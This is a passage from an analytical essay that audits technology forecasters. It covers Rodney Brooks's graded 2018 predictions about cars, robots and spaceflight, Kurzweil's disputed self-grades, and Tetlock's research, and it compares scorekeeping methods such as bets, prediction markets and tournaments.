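These results also don't settle the argument about reliability. A system that completes three-hour tasks 80% of the time will finish a job made up of five such tasks only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), if the failures are independent. AI may have reached this level sooner than people expected, as Todd says, and still be too unreliable for a business to leave unsupervised, as Marcus says.

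The $100 billion in Todd's comparison is also revenue, before the cost of chips and electricity, while Marcus had predicted only that profits would be modest or nonexistent. Todd agrees with the skeptics about the wider economy. He and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and there hasn't been one.

### Choosing the claims and choosing the grader

Todd found company heads slightly overoptimistic, while Taylor marked most of the optimists' predictions for 2025 false. Their results differ mainly because they graded differently. Taylor asked whether an event had happened by its deadline, so a promise that came true three months late counted as false, the same as one that never came true. Todd asked how far off people were. His method gives better grades to anyone who gets the direction right and the date wrong, which would include Zitron if the autumn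 crash turns out to be the end of the bubble.

Changing the grader can matter even more. Luu mentions that fans of the futurist Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86% accuracy, while Luu's own check of the same predictions found 7%. Habryka's audit of Marcus's 2024 tweet had likewise cut a perfect score to less than half. The claims stayed the same in both cases, so the whole gap came from how people read the words and the evidence. An admirer and a critic would have to give the same verdict on a claim like Zitron's about the price of Cursor.

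Luu gave the programmer Steve Yegge a good score and thought Yegge's predictions were even better than the score suggested, because the reasoning was sound. That makes it harder to dismiss Luu's harsh verdict on Zitron as mere fault-finding.

Luu also chose his subjects more fairly in his earlier audit. He took them from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, so he hadn't picked anyone for having been wrong. He chose Zitron because people often cite him, and after seeing a post that mocked Zitron's record. The Zitron audit is therefore good evidence about Zitron but weak evidence about AI skeptics in general. A fair test of skeptics as a group would require listing them before checking their records, then grading optimists by the same rules.

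A dated list solves part of this problem because its author chose the claims before anyone knew the results. Readers who dispute Brooks's grades for robotaxis argue about what "driverless" means, but not about which predictions to count. But his list leaves out his dismissal of GPT-3, and Marcus's lists leave out the "pure fantasy" remark, so an auditor would still have to read everything else they wrote.

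## Mid-2026: the roboticist retires his tables, and the hit rate of the whole list

On 26 July 2026 Brooks retired his tables, which for eight years had given each prediction a row with its date and his later verdicts. He explained that the remaining dates are sparse and that many technologies had gone in directions nobody expected in 2018. His New Year's posts will still cover cars, robotics and AI, and spaceflight, but will mention a 2018 prediction only when its date comes up.

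In January, Brooks had promised to bundle eight years of comments into an archive before dropping the tables, but the July post has no such archive. Its tables give only the predictions, their dates and the colours, without even the comments from 2018. One of those comments, that Uber and ordinary taxis could already do what his NET 2032 taxi would do, is the best evidence against his strict reading of "driverless". Readers now have to piece the record together from the older posts, which are still online. In the Hacker News thread that calvinfo started, a commenter called sinuhe69 had valued the predictions less for their accuracy than for the insight gained from watching Brooks adjust them, which he did in the comments that the July tables omit.

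### Seven calls before the date

In the same post, Brooks graded seven predictions early. He marked the first six correct and the last too optimistic:

| Prediction | Date | Undecided until the end of | His reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 cities | NET 2028 | 2027 | Waymo won't grow fivefold in a year |
| Robot that physically helps the elderly | NET 2028 | 2027 | No robot reliably does even one of the tasks |
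| Robot that carries packages indoors | NET 2028 | 2027 | Nobody has shown a plausible demonstration |
| City area closed to human drivers | NET 2027 | 2026 | No city except perhaps Singapore has considered it |
| Electric cars at 30% of US sales | NET 2027 | 2026 | The share is about a third of that, and carmakers are cutting production |
| Regular orbital flights for paying customers | NET 2027 | 2026 | The main organiser has no flight this year |
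| Suborbital tourist flights more than once a week | BY 2026 | 2026 | Both companies have stopped flying |

All seven of these early calls assume that something won't happen in the time left. An early grade requires no such guess when the event has already happened. Brooks could have marked the NET 2032 taxi prediction wrong for that reason, at least on the ordinary meaning of "driverless", but he gave it his hemming and hawing grade.

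The calls are very probably right. The four that depend on 2026 have less than four weeks to run, and electric cars can't triple their share in that time. But Brooks's comments on the suborbital flights show how quickly a safe-looking verdict can come into doubt. In January 2024 he doubted there would be weekly flights in 2026, and a year later he thought they were impossible. Then Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, more than doubled its flights to seven in 2025 and said it was aiming for one a week. In January 2026 Brooks expected a jump in flights that year. Later that month the company paused the programme for two years to work on landing people on the Moon.

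He was wrong about the jump within weeks, even though he follows the subject closely. He wrote in July that outside events usually delay new technology, but that allows for exceptions, which is a reason to wait.

If he was 98% sure of each of the seven predictions and they were independent, the chance that at least one is wrong would be 1 − 0.98⁷ ≈ 13%. One miss would hardly change his hit rate, but readers learn from rare misses like this whether a forecaster's near-certainty is justified. They will lose that evidence if he doesn't return to the seven when their dates arrive.

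Grading a prediction early is safe when physical limits have already determined the outcome. Brooks predicted that nobody would land cargo on Mars before 2026. Because the trip takes months, he could have marked this prediction correct before the deadline, once the last useful launch date had passed with nothing on its way. The July calls depend instead on what companies and buyers will do.

Because of the early grades, the scorecards for 2027, 2028 and 2029 will have no 2018 prediction to grade unless something happens early. The next to come due are three NET 2030 claims, on 1 January 2030. Of the 19 dates still open, 12 are NET, five are NIML and only two are BY, so most of the remaining predictions would prove right if little happened for a long time.

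### Spaceflight

The space predictions are the easiest to grade because launches are public and have dates. Virgin Galactic flew people on 13 December 2018, in time for BY 2018. Its ship stays below 100 kilometres, the altitude some people consider the edge of space, but the prediction named no altitude. SpaceX took astronauts into orbit in May 2020, between NET 2019 and BY 2021. Boeing was predicted to be the second company to do so, by 2022, but it didn't launch a crew until June 2024, and its capsule returned without them. The customer who had booked a trip around the Moon cancelled in 2024.

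Only one grade in this group is open to serious dispute. Brooks predicted that "regular paying customer orbital flights" would not happen before 2027. By his own count there were three paid flights in 2021, one each in 2022 and 2023, and two each in 2024 and 2025. Paid flights in five consecutive years could count as regular. In July he objected that most passengers on flights organised by the company Axiom were astronauts from countries without rockets of their own, so this wasn't exactly tourism. But his prediction was about paying customers, and those countries paid.

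His 2018 comment offers a better defence. It mentions that Russia had already sold eight such seats, nearly one a year from 2001 to 2009, which he evidently didn't count as regular. The flights may also be getting rarer. Jared Isaacman, who paid for two of the three SpaceX trips bought by rich individuals, became head of NASA in December 2025 and is no longer a customer.

### The full tally

Brooks has now graded 34 of the 53 dates on the 2018 list. In these tables, "by the text" means a verdict as of early December 2026 based on the original wording, "open" means the deadline hasn't passed, and an asterisk marks a verdict that a reasonable judge could dispute.

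| Cars | Date | Self-grade | By the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway lane for driverless cars | NET 2021 | Held, but too optimistic | Correct |
| First driverless taxis, with limits | NET 2022 | Correct | Correct* |
| Driverless package delivery | NET 2023 | Correct | Correct* |
| Garage where cars park themselves | NET 2023 | Correct | Correct |
| Lane with faster, closely spaced cars | NET 2024 | Correct | Correct |
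| Driverless taxis in ten cities | NET 2025 | Correct | Correct |
| Area closed to human drivers | NET 2027 | Correct, early | Open |
| Electric cars at 30% of sales | NET 2027 | Correct, early | Open |
| Driverless taxis in 50 cities | NET 2028 | Correct, early | Open |
| Driverless taxi that goes anywhere | NET 2032 | Hemming and hawing | Wrong* |

| Robotics and AI | Date | Self-grade | By the text |
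|---|---|---|---|
| Academics grumble about deep learning | BY 2017 | Correct | Correct |
| Technical press reports its limits | BY 2018 | Correct | Correct |
| Popular press says its era is over | BY 2020 | Correct | Wrong* |
| Investors want more than deep learning | NET 2021 | Too pessimistic | Impossible to grade* |
| Turing test and Asimov's laws outgrown | NET 2022 | Correct | Correct |
| "Next big thing" beyond deep learning | NET 2023 | Correct | Correct* |
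| The same | BY 2027 | Correct | Open* |
| Agent with long-term context, demonstration | NET 2023 | Correct | Correct |
| The same, deployed | 2025 | Too optimistic | Correct* |
| Package-carrying robot, demonstration | NET 2025 | Correct | Correct |
| Robot that gets around most homes, demonstration | NET 2026 | Correct | Correct* |
| Robot that helps the elderly | NET 2028 | Correct, early | Open |
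| Package-carrying robot, deployed | NET 2028 | Correct, early | Open |

| Space travel | Date | Self-grade | By the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private suborbital flight with people | BY 2018 | Correct | Correct |
| People in orbit on an American rocket | NET 2019 | Correct | Correct |
| The same | BY 2021 | Correct | Correct |
| The same, by two companies | BY 2022 | Too optimistic | Wrong |
| A few handfuls of suborbital customers | NET 2020 | Correct | Correct |
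| Two customers fly around the Moon | NET 2020 | Correct | Correct |
| Suborbital flights more than once a week | NET 2022 | Correct | Correct |
| The same | BY 2026 | Too optimistic, early | Open |
| Cargo on Mars | NET 2026 | Correct | Correct |
| Regular paid orbital flights | NET 2027 | Correct, early | Open* |
| Hyperloop between two cities | NIML | Correct, early | Open |

These are the resulting hit rates. The plain 2025 date is grouped with the BY claims because Brooks graded it like one, and verdicts that are open or impossible to give don't count in the last three columns:

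| Format | Self-grade | By the text | All disputes go against him | All disputes go his way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NET | 22 of 24 (92%) | 16 of 17 (94%) | 12 of 19 (63%) | 17 of 17 (100%) |
| BY | 6 of 9 (67%) | 5 of 7 (71%) | 5 of 8 (63%) | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| NIML | 1 of 1 | None settled | None settled | None settled |
| Total | 29 of 34 (85%) | 21 of 24 (88%) | 17 of 27 (63%) | 24 of 25 (96%) |

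Brooks has between one miss and ten, depending on how a judge settles the ten dates marked with an asterisk. The two "next big thing" dates are linked, since a judge who thinks language models qualified in December 2022 has to mark NET 2023 wrong and BY 2027 right. If the four-legged robots count as robots that can get around a home, two of the 19 open dates are also wrong, which the table does not show.

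His own total is slightly lower than the total from grading by the text, so he hasn't inflated his score overall. He was lenient on his predictions about the popular press, the next big thing and the taxi, but strict on those about the investors and the conversational agent, and the two nearly cancel out. The totals are therefore close even though he and an outside judge differ on 13 of the 34 verdicts, eight of them only because he graded before the deadline.

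Brooks almost never said that something would take longer than it did, but he was less reliable when he said that something would happen by a given date. Only seven BY claims have been settled, so one changed verdict would move their hit rate by 14 percentage points, and the gap between the formats could partly be luck. Still, two of the five correct BY claims were only about academics and journalists noticing the limits of deep learning.

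The NET rate barely changes however a grader treats easy questions. Removing the claims about both freeway lanes and the garage, which hardly anyone was trying to build, lowers it from 94% to 93%. Nearly every claim in the group came true, so the rate can't show which ones took skill.

After one year and five correct predictions, Brooks (2019) joked in *Predictions Scorecard* that there was "only one direction to go from here". His accuracy has since fallen more slowly than most forecasters' would, partly because his list consists mostly of things he expected not to happen soon.

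### Was he "a little too optimistic"?

In January 2026 Brooks concluded that his predictions had held up pretty well, "though overall I was a little too optimistic". The hit rate can't show whether he was too optimistic, so testing that requires reading his NET dates as estimates of when the events would happen.

Of the 16 NET claims that are correct as written, nine concern events that still haven't happened: both freeway lanes, the garage, the package vehicles, the two robot demonstrations, the weekly suborbital flights, the Moon trip and the Mars cargo. Brooks has a light blue grade for NET events that run late, and he first used it a year after the NET date. By that standard, seven of these nine would be light blue. The home robot demonstration and the Mars cargo, both dated 2026, are not late enough yet.

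"A little" is also too mild for his largest errors. Battery cars rose from about 5.9% of US sales in 2022 to just under 8.5% in 2025, with their share growing roughly 13% a year. At that pace, they would reach 30% around 2035, eight years after his date. He now doubts that anyone will land on Mars before 2040 or settle there before 2050, though his dates were 2032 and 2036. He wrote in July that his 2028 date for robots that help the elderly would be correct, but that the real date was "much, much further away". All of these predictions are likely to be marked correct.

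Some of his dates were close. In his January 2023 scorecard, Brooks described three rides he took one evening in May 2022 in what he called a "truly driverless" taxi in San Francisco. Cruise ran the service from about 10:30 at night to 5 in the morning, in good weather, and avoided the most crowded parts of the city. It lacked the marked stops he had predicted, but otherwise it was almost exactly the limited first service he had described, and it came in the first year he had allowed for. A year later he decided that the taxis hadn't been driverless because people had helped them remotely, so he stopped counting one of his best estimates as correct in order to keep his definition strict.

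He was also too pessimistic about taxis that go wherever the passenger asks, which arrived about eight years before his date, unless remote help disqualifies them. His summary, that he was too optimistic, is therefore right about rockets, electric cars and household robots, where it understates the problem, but wrong about the boldest prediction in the car table. It is also a comfortable verdict for a skeptic, because it implies that he should have doubted the technology even more.

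### Five predictions for a decade

Brooks will now give more attention to five predictions he posted on 26 March 2025. Brooks describes them as being about developments through 1 January 2036, and they don't say when any particular event will happen:

| Subject | Prediction, in short | What could prove it wrong | Word a grader must define |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers | The successful ones will imitate physical systems directly, like analog computers | A general-purpose digital machine does valuable work | "Successful" |
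| Self-driving cars | Waymo, then Zoox, will decide whether they succeed in the US | Another company runs a large driverless service | "Matters" |
| Humanoid robots | Hands in use stay far worse than human ones, and walking robots stay unsafe near people | Walking robots work safely among people without a new kind of mechanism | "Pathetic" |
| Neural computation | Researchers explore alternatives to today's artificial neurons, with no clear winner by 2036 | One alternative clearly wins | "Clear" |
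| Language models | Tracing outputs to data, and mechanisms that restrain the models, will be key to good products | Hard to say | "Key" |

The car prediction is the easiest to test. Brooks wrote that only Waymo and Zoox matter, so a large Tesla service with nobody in the cars would prove him wrong. He thinks Tesla isn't on a path to a real service. A commenter called porphyra found that too strong, since people had already seen empty Teslas driving around Austin.

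The prediction about neural computation includes an implicit NET date, since it rules out a clear winner before 2036. Brooks argues that today's networks are so expensive to train and need so much memory that researchers have a huge incentive to replace them, but that ten years is too short to turn a laboratory idea into something that works at scale. He also predicts some "small and impactful" academic work, which is almost certain to come true.

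The wording of the language model prediction is already a problem. In it, Brooks favours models that can explain "which data led to what outputs". In his first review, he counted it as progress that Google's Gemini now gives links to sources. A link shows where a reader can check a statement, but not necessarily which of the billions of words in the training data led the model to make it. Building a model that shows this would be far harder. If links are enough, much of this prediction had come true before the decade began.

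#### Thirty-five, or 35 bits?

The evidence for the quantum prediction contained a plain mistake. Brooks wanted to show how far digital quantum computers are from breaking RSA, a common form of encryption that is safe only while nobody can factor very large numbers. In 2001 a quantum computer factored 15, a four-bit number. Brooks wrote that by late 2024 the record was 35 bits, or numbers up to about 34 billion. He counted 31 doublings in 23 years and estimated that it could take another 500 years to reach the 1,024-bit numbers used in the smallest version of RSA.

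The commenter Strilanc checked the paper Brooks had cited and found that the largest number factored was 35 itself, which has only six bits. The mix-up is understandable, because the same paper describes an ordinary supercomputer that factored a 39-bit number by simulating a quantum computer. Strilanc said the people who factored 35 probably needed to know the answer to design the circuit. Strilanc knew of only one number, 15, that a quantum computer had factored without such help.

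The correction makes progress look much slower. At 31 doublings in 23 years, the remaining 989 would take about 730 years, so Brooks's estimate of 500 years was too low even before the correction. Going from 15 to 35 is only about 1.2 doublings, and at that rate the wait would be around 19,000 years. By Brooks's own measure, his doubts about digital machines were too mild. But Strilanc also thinks it is the wrong measure, because the record won't move much until engineers can correct the machines' errors, and after that it could move quickly. If so, neither the 500-year nor the 19,000-year figure is a meaningful estimate.

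In the same post, Brooks urged himself to predict only "in fields where I know something". Quantum computing, the first item on his new list, is the furthest from his own work.

Even the end date is unclear. In January he wrote that the decade runs from 2026 through 2035, but he used "beyond 2036" in the humanoid prediction, and in July he promised to review all five predictions until 1 January 2037. If a robot hand as good as a person's went on sale in June 2036, he would be wrong by the prediction's wording, even though the decade he set for it would already be over.

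## How the lists compare with forecasts scored by others

Brooks and Marcus write their own questions, choose their own deadlines and give their own grades. The experts in the best-known study of expert forecasting did none of these things. Over almost 20 years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from some 280 people whose work involved forecasting, such as economists, intelligence analysts and journalists. For each question, an expert divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing, holding or gaining ground at the next election. Tetlock then checked what had happened and scored everyone by the same rules.

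Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, report that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing, but slightly worse than a simple rule that always predicted more of the same. They also report that statistical models beat everyone. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, adds that the experts did far better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates. He also cites an objection from the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks the format made random guessing look too good because it offered only three answers, all of them plausible.

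Brooks and Marcus also mostly predict more of the same, which helps explain their high hit rates. The skeptics' lists contain many predictions that something that has never happened won't happen in the coming year, which has worked well for household robots, but almost no predictions that a growing quantity will keep growing. Someone who consistently predicted more of the same would have expected chatbots to keep making mistakes, but also test scores and revenue to keep climbing steeply.

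Tetlock's experts differed mainly in how they thought. Those he called foxes drew on many sources and talked in probabilities, and they forecast better than hedgehogs, who applied one big idea everywhere and were more likely to call things certain or impossible. When events surprised them, foxes changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount their own earlier odds required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

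Brooks and Marcus look more like hedgehogs. Each has a big idea, slow deployment for Brooks and unreliable language models for Marcus, and Brooks's claim to be "100% sure" of his NET dates is typical hedgehog language. But Brooks changed his mind about language models, which he described first as a possible niche and within a year as the indisputable next big thing. He gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate whether he changed his view enough.

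### Excuses and fair corrections

When their forecasts failed, Tetlock's experts defended themselves in several standard ways. Many said they had been almost right. Some said they had made the right mistake, because it was better to err on the side of caution. Others said the questions covered too short a time and the long-run trend would vindicate them. By the end, experts who had started out confident in their forecasting sounded like radical skeptics about its value.

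Marcus's position on the AI bubble is close to "right but early". He may still be right about the economics, but he had named 2025 as the peak, and share prices kept rising into 2026. His 2026 list also contains an unusual version of the "right mistake", because he said in advance that the list would be less accurate for a welcome reason. Zitron now sees little use in putting dates on predictions, a conclusion that Tetlock's disappointed experts also reached.

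Brooks uses these defences less. He expected two companies to have launched people into orbit by 2022, and when only one had, he didn't claim a near miss. His disputes are usually about what a word meant, which isn't necessarily an excuse, since somebody has to interpret a vague question.

A correction is easier to accept if the forecaster published his interpretation before anyone knew the result and applies it to every prediction that uses the word. Brooks's refusal to count electric helicopters as flying cars is fair, because he wrote the definition in 2018 and has kept to it. Marcus's exclusion of chip makers from AI profits is also reasonable, since it predates Habryka's audit. Brooks's strict reading of "driverless" is harder to accept, because he published it only after the prediction and dropped it for the 50-city claim.

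Collins mentions that hardly any of Tetlock's experts extended the near-miss defence to rivals whose predictions had failed. Brooks at least applies the same reading of "driverless" to both sides, but it helps him in both cases, since under it the executives' promises remain unfulfilled and his own prediction has not failed.

### An optimist grades himself

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, has also published grades for his own predictions. His 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, made many predictions for 2009. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) marked 115 of 147 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning they would probably come true within a year or two. He marked 17 as partly correct and three as wrong.

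Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, then recruited volunteers to grade the same book. He split it into 172 statements and gave each person a separate random order, so that nobody could pick the easy ones. Nine people made 531 assessments on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group worked through the statements on Youtopia, a site where volunteers collect points for good causes. *Assessing Kurzweil* has the results:

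| Grader | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 86%, including the "essentially correct" | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% true or weakly true | 46% false or weakly false |
| Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% |

Luu's later check, which put the figure at 7%, was harsher still.

Timing explains little of the gap. Without the 12 late predictions, Kurzweil's score would still be 78%. Armstrong also told the volunteers in *Assessing Kurzweil* to give every prediction until the end of 2011 to come true, so their scores already allowed for lateness.

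The number of predictions counted varies surprisingly, but that doesn't explain the difference in scores either. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* quotes another self-assessment in which Kurzweil counted only 108 predictions in the book and marked 102 as correct or essentially correct. But even if Armstrong's 25 extra statements were all false, Kurzweil's 127 hits would still be 74% of the total of 172.

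Most of the gap therefore comes from how people interpreted the predictions and the facts. Kurzweil marked himself correct that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and his examples included a jacket with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. He also marked himself correct that most portable computers wouldn't have keyboards, because he counted music players and cameras as computers. Armstrong had told his volunteers to give no benefit of the doubt and to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood. Someone who read Kurzweil's report only after grading the predictions wrote in *Kurzweil's predictions* that Kurzweil had settled nearly every ambiguity in his own favour.

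The volunteers could have been wrong too. A commenter suggested that they might not know how widespread the newest gadgets were, and proposed showing them Kurzweil's evidence to see whether their grades changed. That would have been a good test, because it would have separated disagreements about facts from disagreements about what the words meant.

Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was a very poor judge of his own predictions but an acceptable forecaster, since even 30% is well above chance for such specific claims. When readers asked what the chance rate was, nobody could calculate it. A better baseline might come from one commenter's copy of the book, in which the commenter, then a high-school student, had marked the predictions they agreed with. Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, from the same book, did considerably worse, with more than half rated strongly wrong in *Assessing Kurzweil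 predictions about 2019* (2020).

In 2002, Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, under rules they had negotiated in detail. Kurzweil accepts that he will have lost if a computer first passes in 2033, but he argues that his vision will still have been essentially correct, because his critics think he is wrong by centuries. This "right but early" argument is his best defence, and it has some merit, since four years is a small error on such a question. If he had given probabilities for several dates, he would have earned credit for a near miss.

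Brooks's grades are far more accurate than Kurzweil's, since his total is close to the score his predictions earn as originally worded. One reason is that Brooks usually predicted that nobody would have done something, whereas Kurzweil often predicted that something would be "common", a word that a lenient judge can interpret loosely.

### Does accountability make people more accurate?

Publishing a list makes its author answerable to readers, but that doesn't guarantee better forecasts. Tetlock told Beck (2017) that accountability almost always changes how people decide, though not always for the better. The effect depends on who answers to whom, for what, and under which rules. Sometimes people conform to their audience's views. Marcus's subscribers chose a newsletter known for criticizing AI companies, so they may put little pressure on him to become more optimistic.

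There is good experimental evidence that making forecasters answer for their results can help, although earlier research had suggested that it worsens judgement. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to answer for their results, for how they had reached their judgements, or for neither. Answering for results proved beneficial over the ten months of the study, a longer period than in the earlier research.

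Those forecasters couldn't grade themselves, however, and they had a steady supply of questions to learn from. Weather forecasters have the same advantage. Gardner and Tetlock count them among the best-calibrated professionals because they make explicit predictions and soon find out whether they were right. Brooks gets such feedback once a year at most, and the practice hasn't made his predictions easier to grade. The five he added in 2025 are vaguer than most of those from 2018.

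### Four ways to keep score

Some of Brooks's readers want someone else to grade his predictions. In the Hacker News thread on *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01*, the commenter qznc wrote that anyone who wants a credible scorecard should put it on a platform such as Metaculus or Polymarket. A year later, in the thread that calvinfo started, renewiltord preferred prediction markets because people's verdicts on their own forecasts depend mostly on how they see themselves. Another commenter, kqr, pointed people who want to make forecasts to a yearly contest on Metaculus.

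These arrangements solve different problems:

| | Dated | Probabilities | Criteria fixed in advance | Independent judge | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-graded list | Yes | No, apart from Marcus's three levels for 2025 | Sometimes | No | None |
| Bet with judges | Yes | Only a limit implied by the odds | Mostly, with discretion for the judges | Yes | The opponent's view |
| Prediction market | Yes | Yes, as a price | Yes, but some are badly written | Usually, though on some sites the question's author decides | The price |
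| Tournament | Yes | Yes, from each forecaster | Yes | Yes | The other forecasters |

A prediction market combines everyone's trades into one probability, so it would test Brooks only if he traded or published his own probability alongside the market price. A tournament such as those on Metaculus is a better test because it records each person's forecasts and compares them with everyone else's on the same questions.

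A bet forces two people to agree on terms, as Marcus and Brundage did, but a bettor can still build a good record by making safe choices. Luu says Caplan was 100% accurate because he made very conservative predictions and took the other side of other people's bad bets. Many of the skeptics' predictions were correct for the same reasons.

Brooks and Marcus have little to gain from a tournament. Tetlock and Gardner explain in *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It* that everyone expects a famous pundit to beat ordinary people, so the pundit can at best meet expectations and has a good chance of losing. The skeptics therefore deserve some credit for publishing any record. Tetlock and Gardner also note that readers forget most forecasts, including those in The Economist's yearly preview, which for 2011 missed the Arab uprisings and the Japanese tsunami.

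Other readers think a score alone would leave out the most valuable part of Brooks's posts. The commenter sinuhe69, who liked watching him adjust his views, argued that language is too limited for yes-or-no verdicts and that people learn more from the grey areas. Even rexreed, who found the predictions too safe, would have preferred to read about what has to happen before a technology can work. An engineer learns more from Brooks's explanation of why a robot without touch will struggle to find an object in a bag than from a green cell.

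But a forecaster can publish both commentary and a probability that others can score. Brooks could post a probability on Metaculus and still write 10,000 words about it, and sinuhe69 also wanted predictions to come with a percentage. Commentary without a score has a serious weakness, because a fluent writer can make almost any outcome look instructive.

### Where platforms fail

Most of what researchers know about good forecasting comes from short-range questions. Tetlock's team won a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the questions generally covered events more than a month but less than a year ahead, and the organisers chose them so that a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, which would have excluded most of Brooks's list.

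Long horizons are a problem for markets because traders have to tie up their money. Suppose a contract pays $1 on 1 January 2050 if nobody has built a Hyperloop between two cities. Someone who is certain of winning but could earn 4% a year elsewhere should pay no more than about 41 cents (1/1.04²³ ≈ 0.41). Unless the market pays interest, the price would imply a probability of about 41% for a near-certain outcome.

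Old forecasts are also hard to check. Many are too imprecise to grade, and Open Philanthropy warns in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* that even a precise forecast can become uncheckable if an agency stops measuring the quantity. The paper does include a clear forecast from 1980, which predicted a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000. The true figure was about 6.1 billion.

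Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, examined forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997. In a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, they write that the results undercut two common claims: that specialists barely beat well-informed generalists, and that accuracy falls over longer horizons. These forecasts concerned slow-moving political conditions, however, so the results may not apply to AI, which has changed faster.

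In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had specialists and superforecasters hold structured discussions about threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more worried, especially about AI in the long run, and neither group changed the other's views much. A good record in other fields may not mean someone will forecast AI well, since superforecasters were among those who most underestimated recent AI progress in Todd's comparison.

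Forecasting platforms can also end up with badly worded questions. If someone had copied Brooks's taxi prediction onto Metaculus word for word, its staff would have had to decide what "driverless" meant, though readers would have known that the staff had no forecasting record of their own to protect. Gardner and Tetlock, who want public tallies of pundits' accuracy, admit that finding a judge both sides trust would be an enormous challenge.

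### Rewriting the taxi prediction

In 2018 Brooks could have replaced his claim that no driverless taxi would go wherever its passengers asked before 2032 with a question like this:

> Before 1 January 2032, will a company sell rides to the general public, in cars carrying only passengers, between any two street addresses in an area of at least 20 square miles within one of the 20 largest US cities? The car must stop within 200 metres of each address. Remote staff may advise the car but may not steer it. The staff of Metaculus will judge the outcome from the company's published service map and its state permits.

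Waymo's San Francisco service met these conditions by the end of 2024, so the answer is yes. The wording allows for Brooks's half-block walks and excludes the early service in Chandler.

It helps to ask the same question with an earlier deadline, such as 1 January 2022, for which the answer is no. These are the squared errors for three forecasters:

| Forecaster | Before 2022 | Before 2032 | Average |
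|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks, "100% sure" it won't happen | 0%: error 0 | 0%: error 1 | 0.50 |
| Someone who believed the carmakers | 95%: error 0.90 | 99%: error 0.0001 | 0.45 |
| A simple rule: 5% chance each year from 2018 | 19%: error 0.03 | 51%: error 0.24 | 0.14 |

Brooks was right about 2022 and the carmakers' believer was right about 2032, but each was also certain about the other date and had a large error there. If Brooks had said 20% for 2032, his error on that date would have been 0.64 instead of 1. The simple rule scores better than both, as would any constant yearly chance from 1% to 20%, but two linked questions are far too few to rank anyone.

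Brooks could have protected his strict reading by adding a second question, identical except that remote staff may help no more than once every 1,000 miles. Waymo's California figures fall well short of that standard, so the question would still be open and he could still win. But until those figures became public, even a fair judge would have had no source for settling it.
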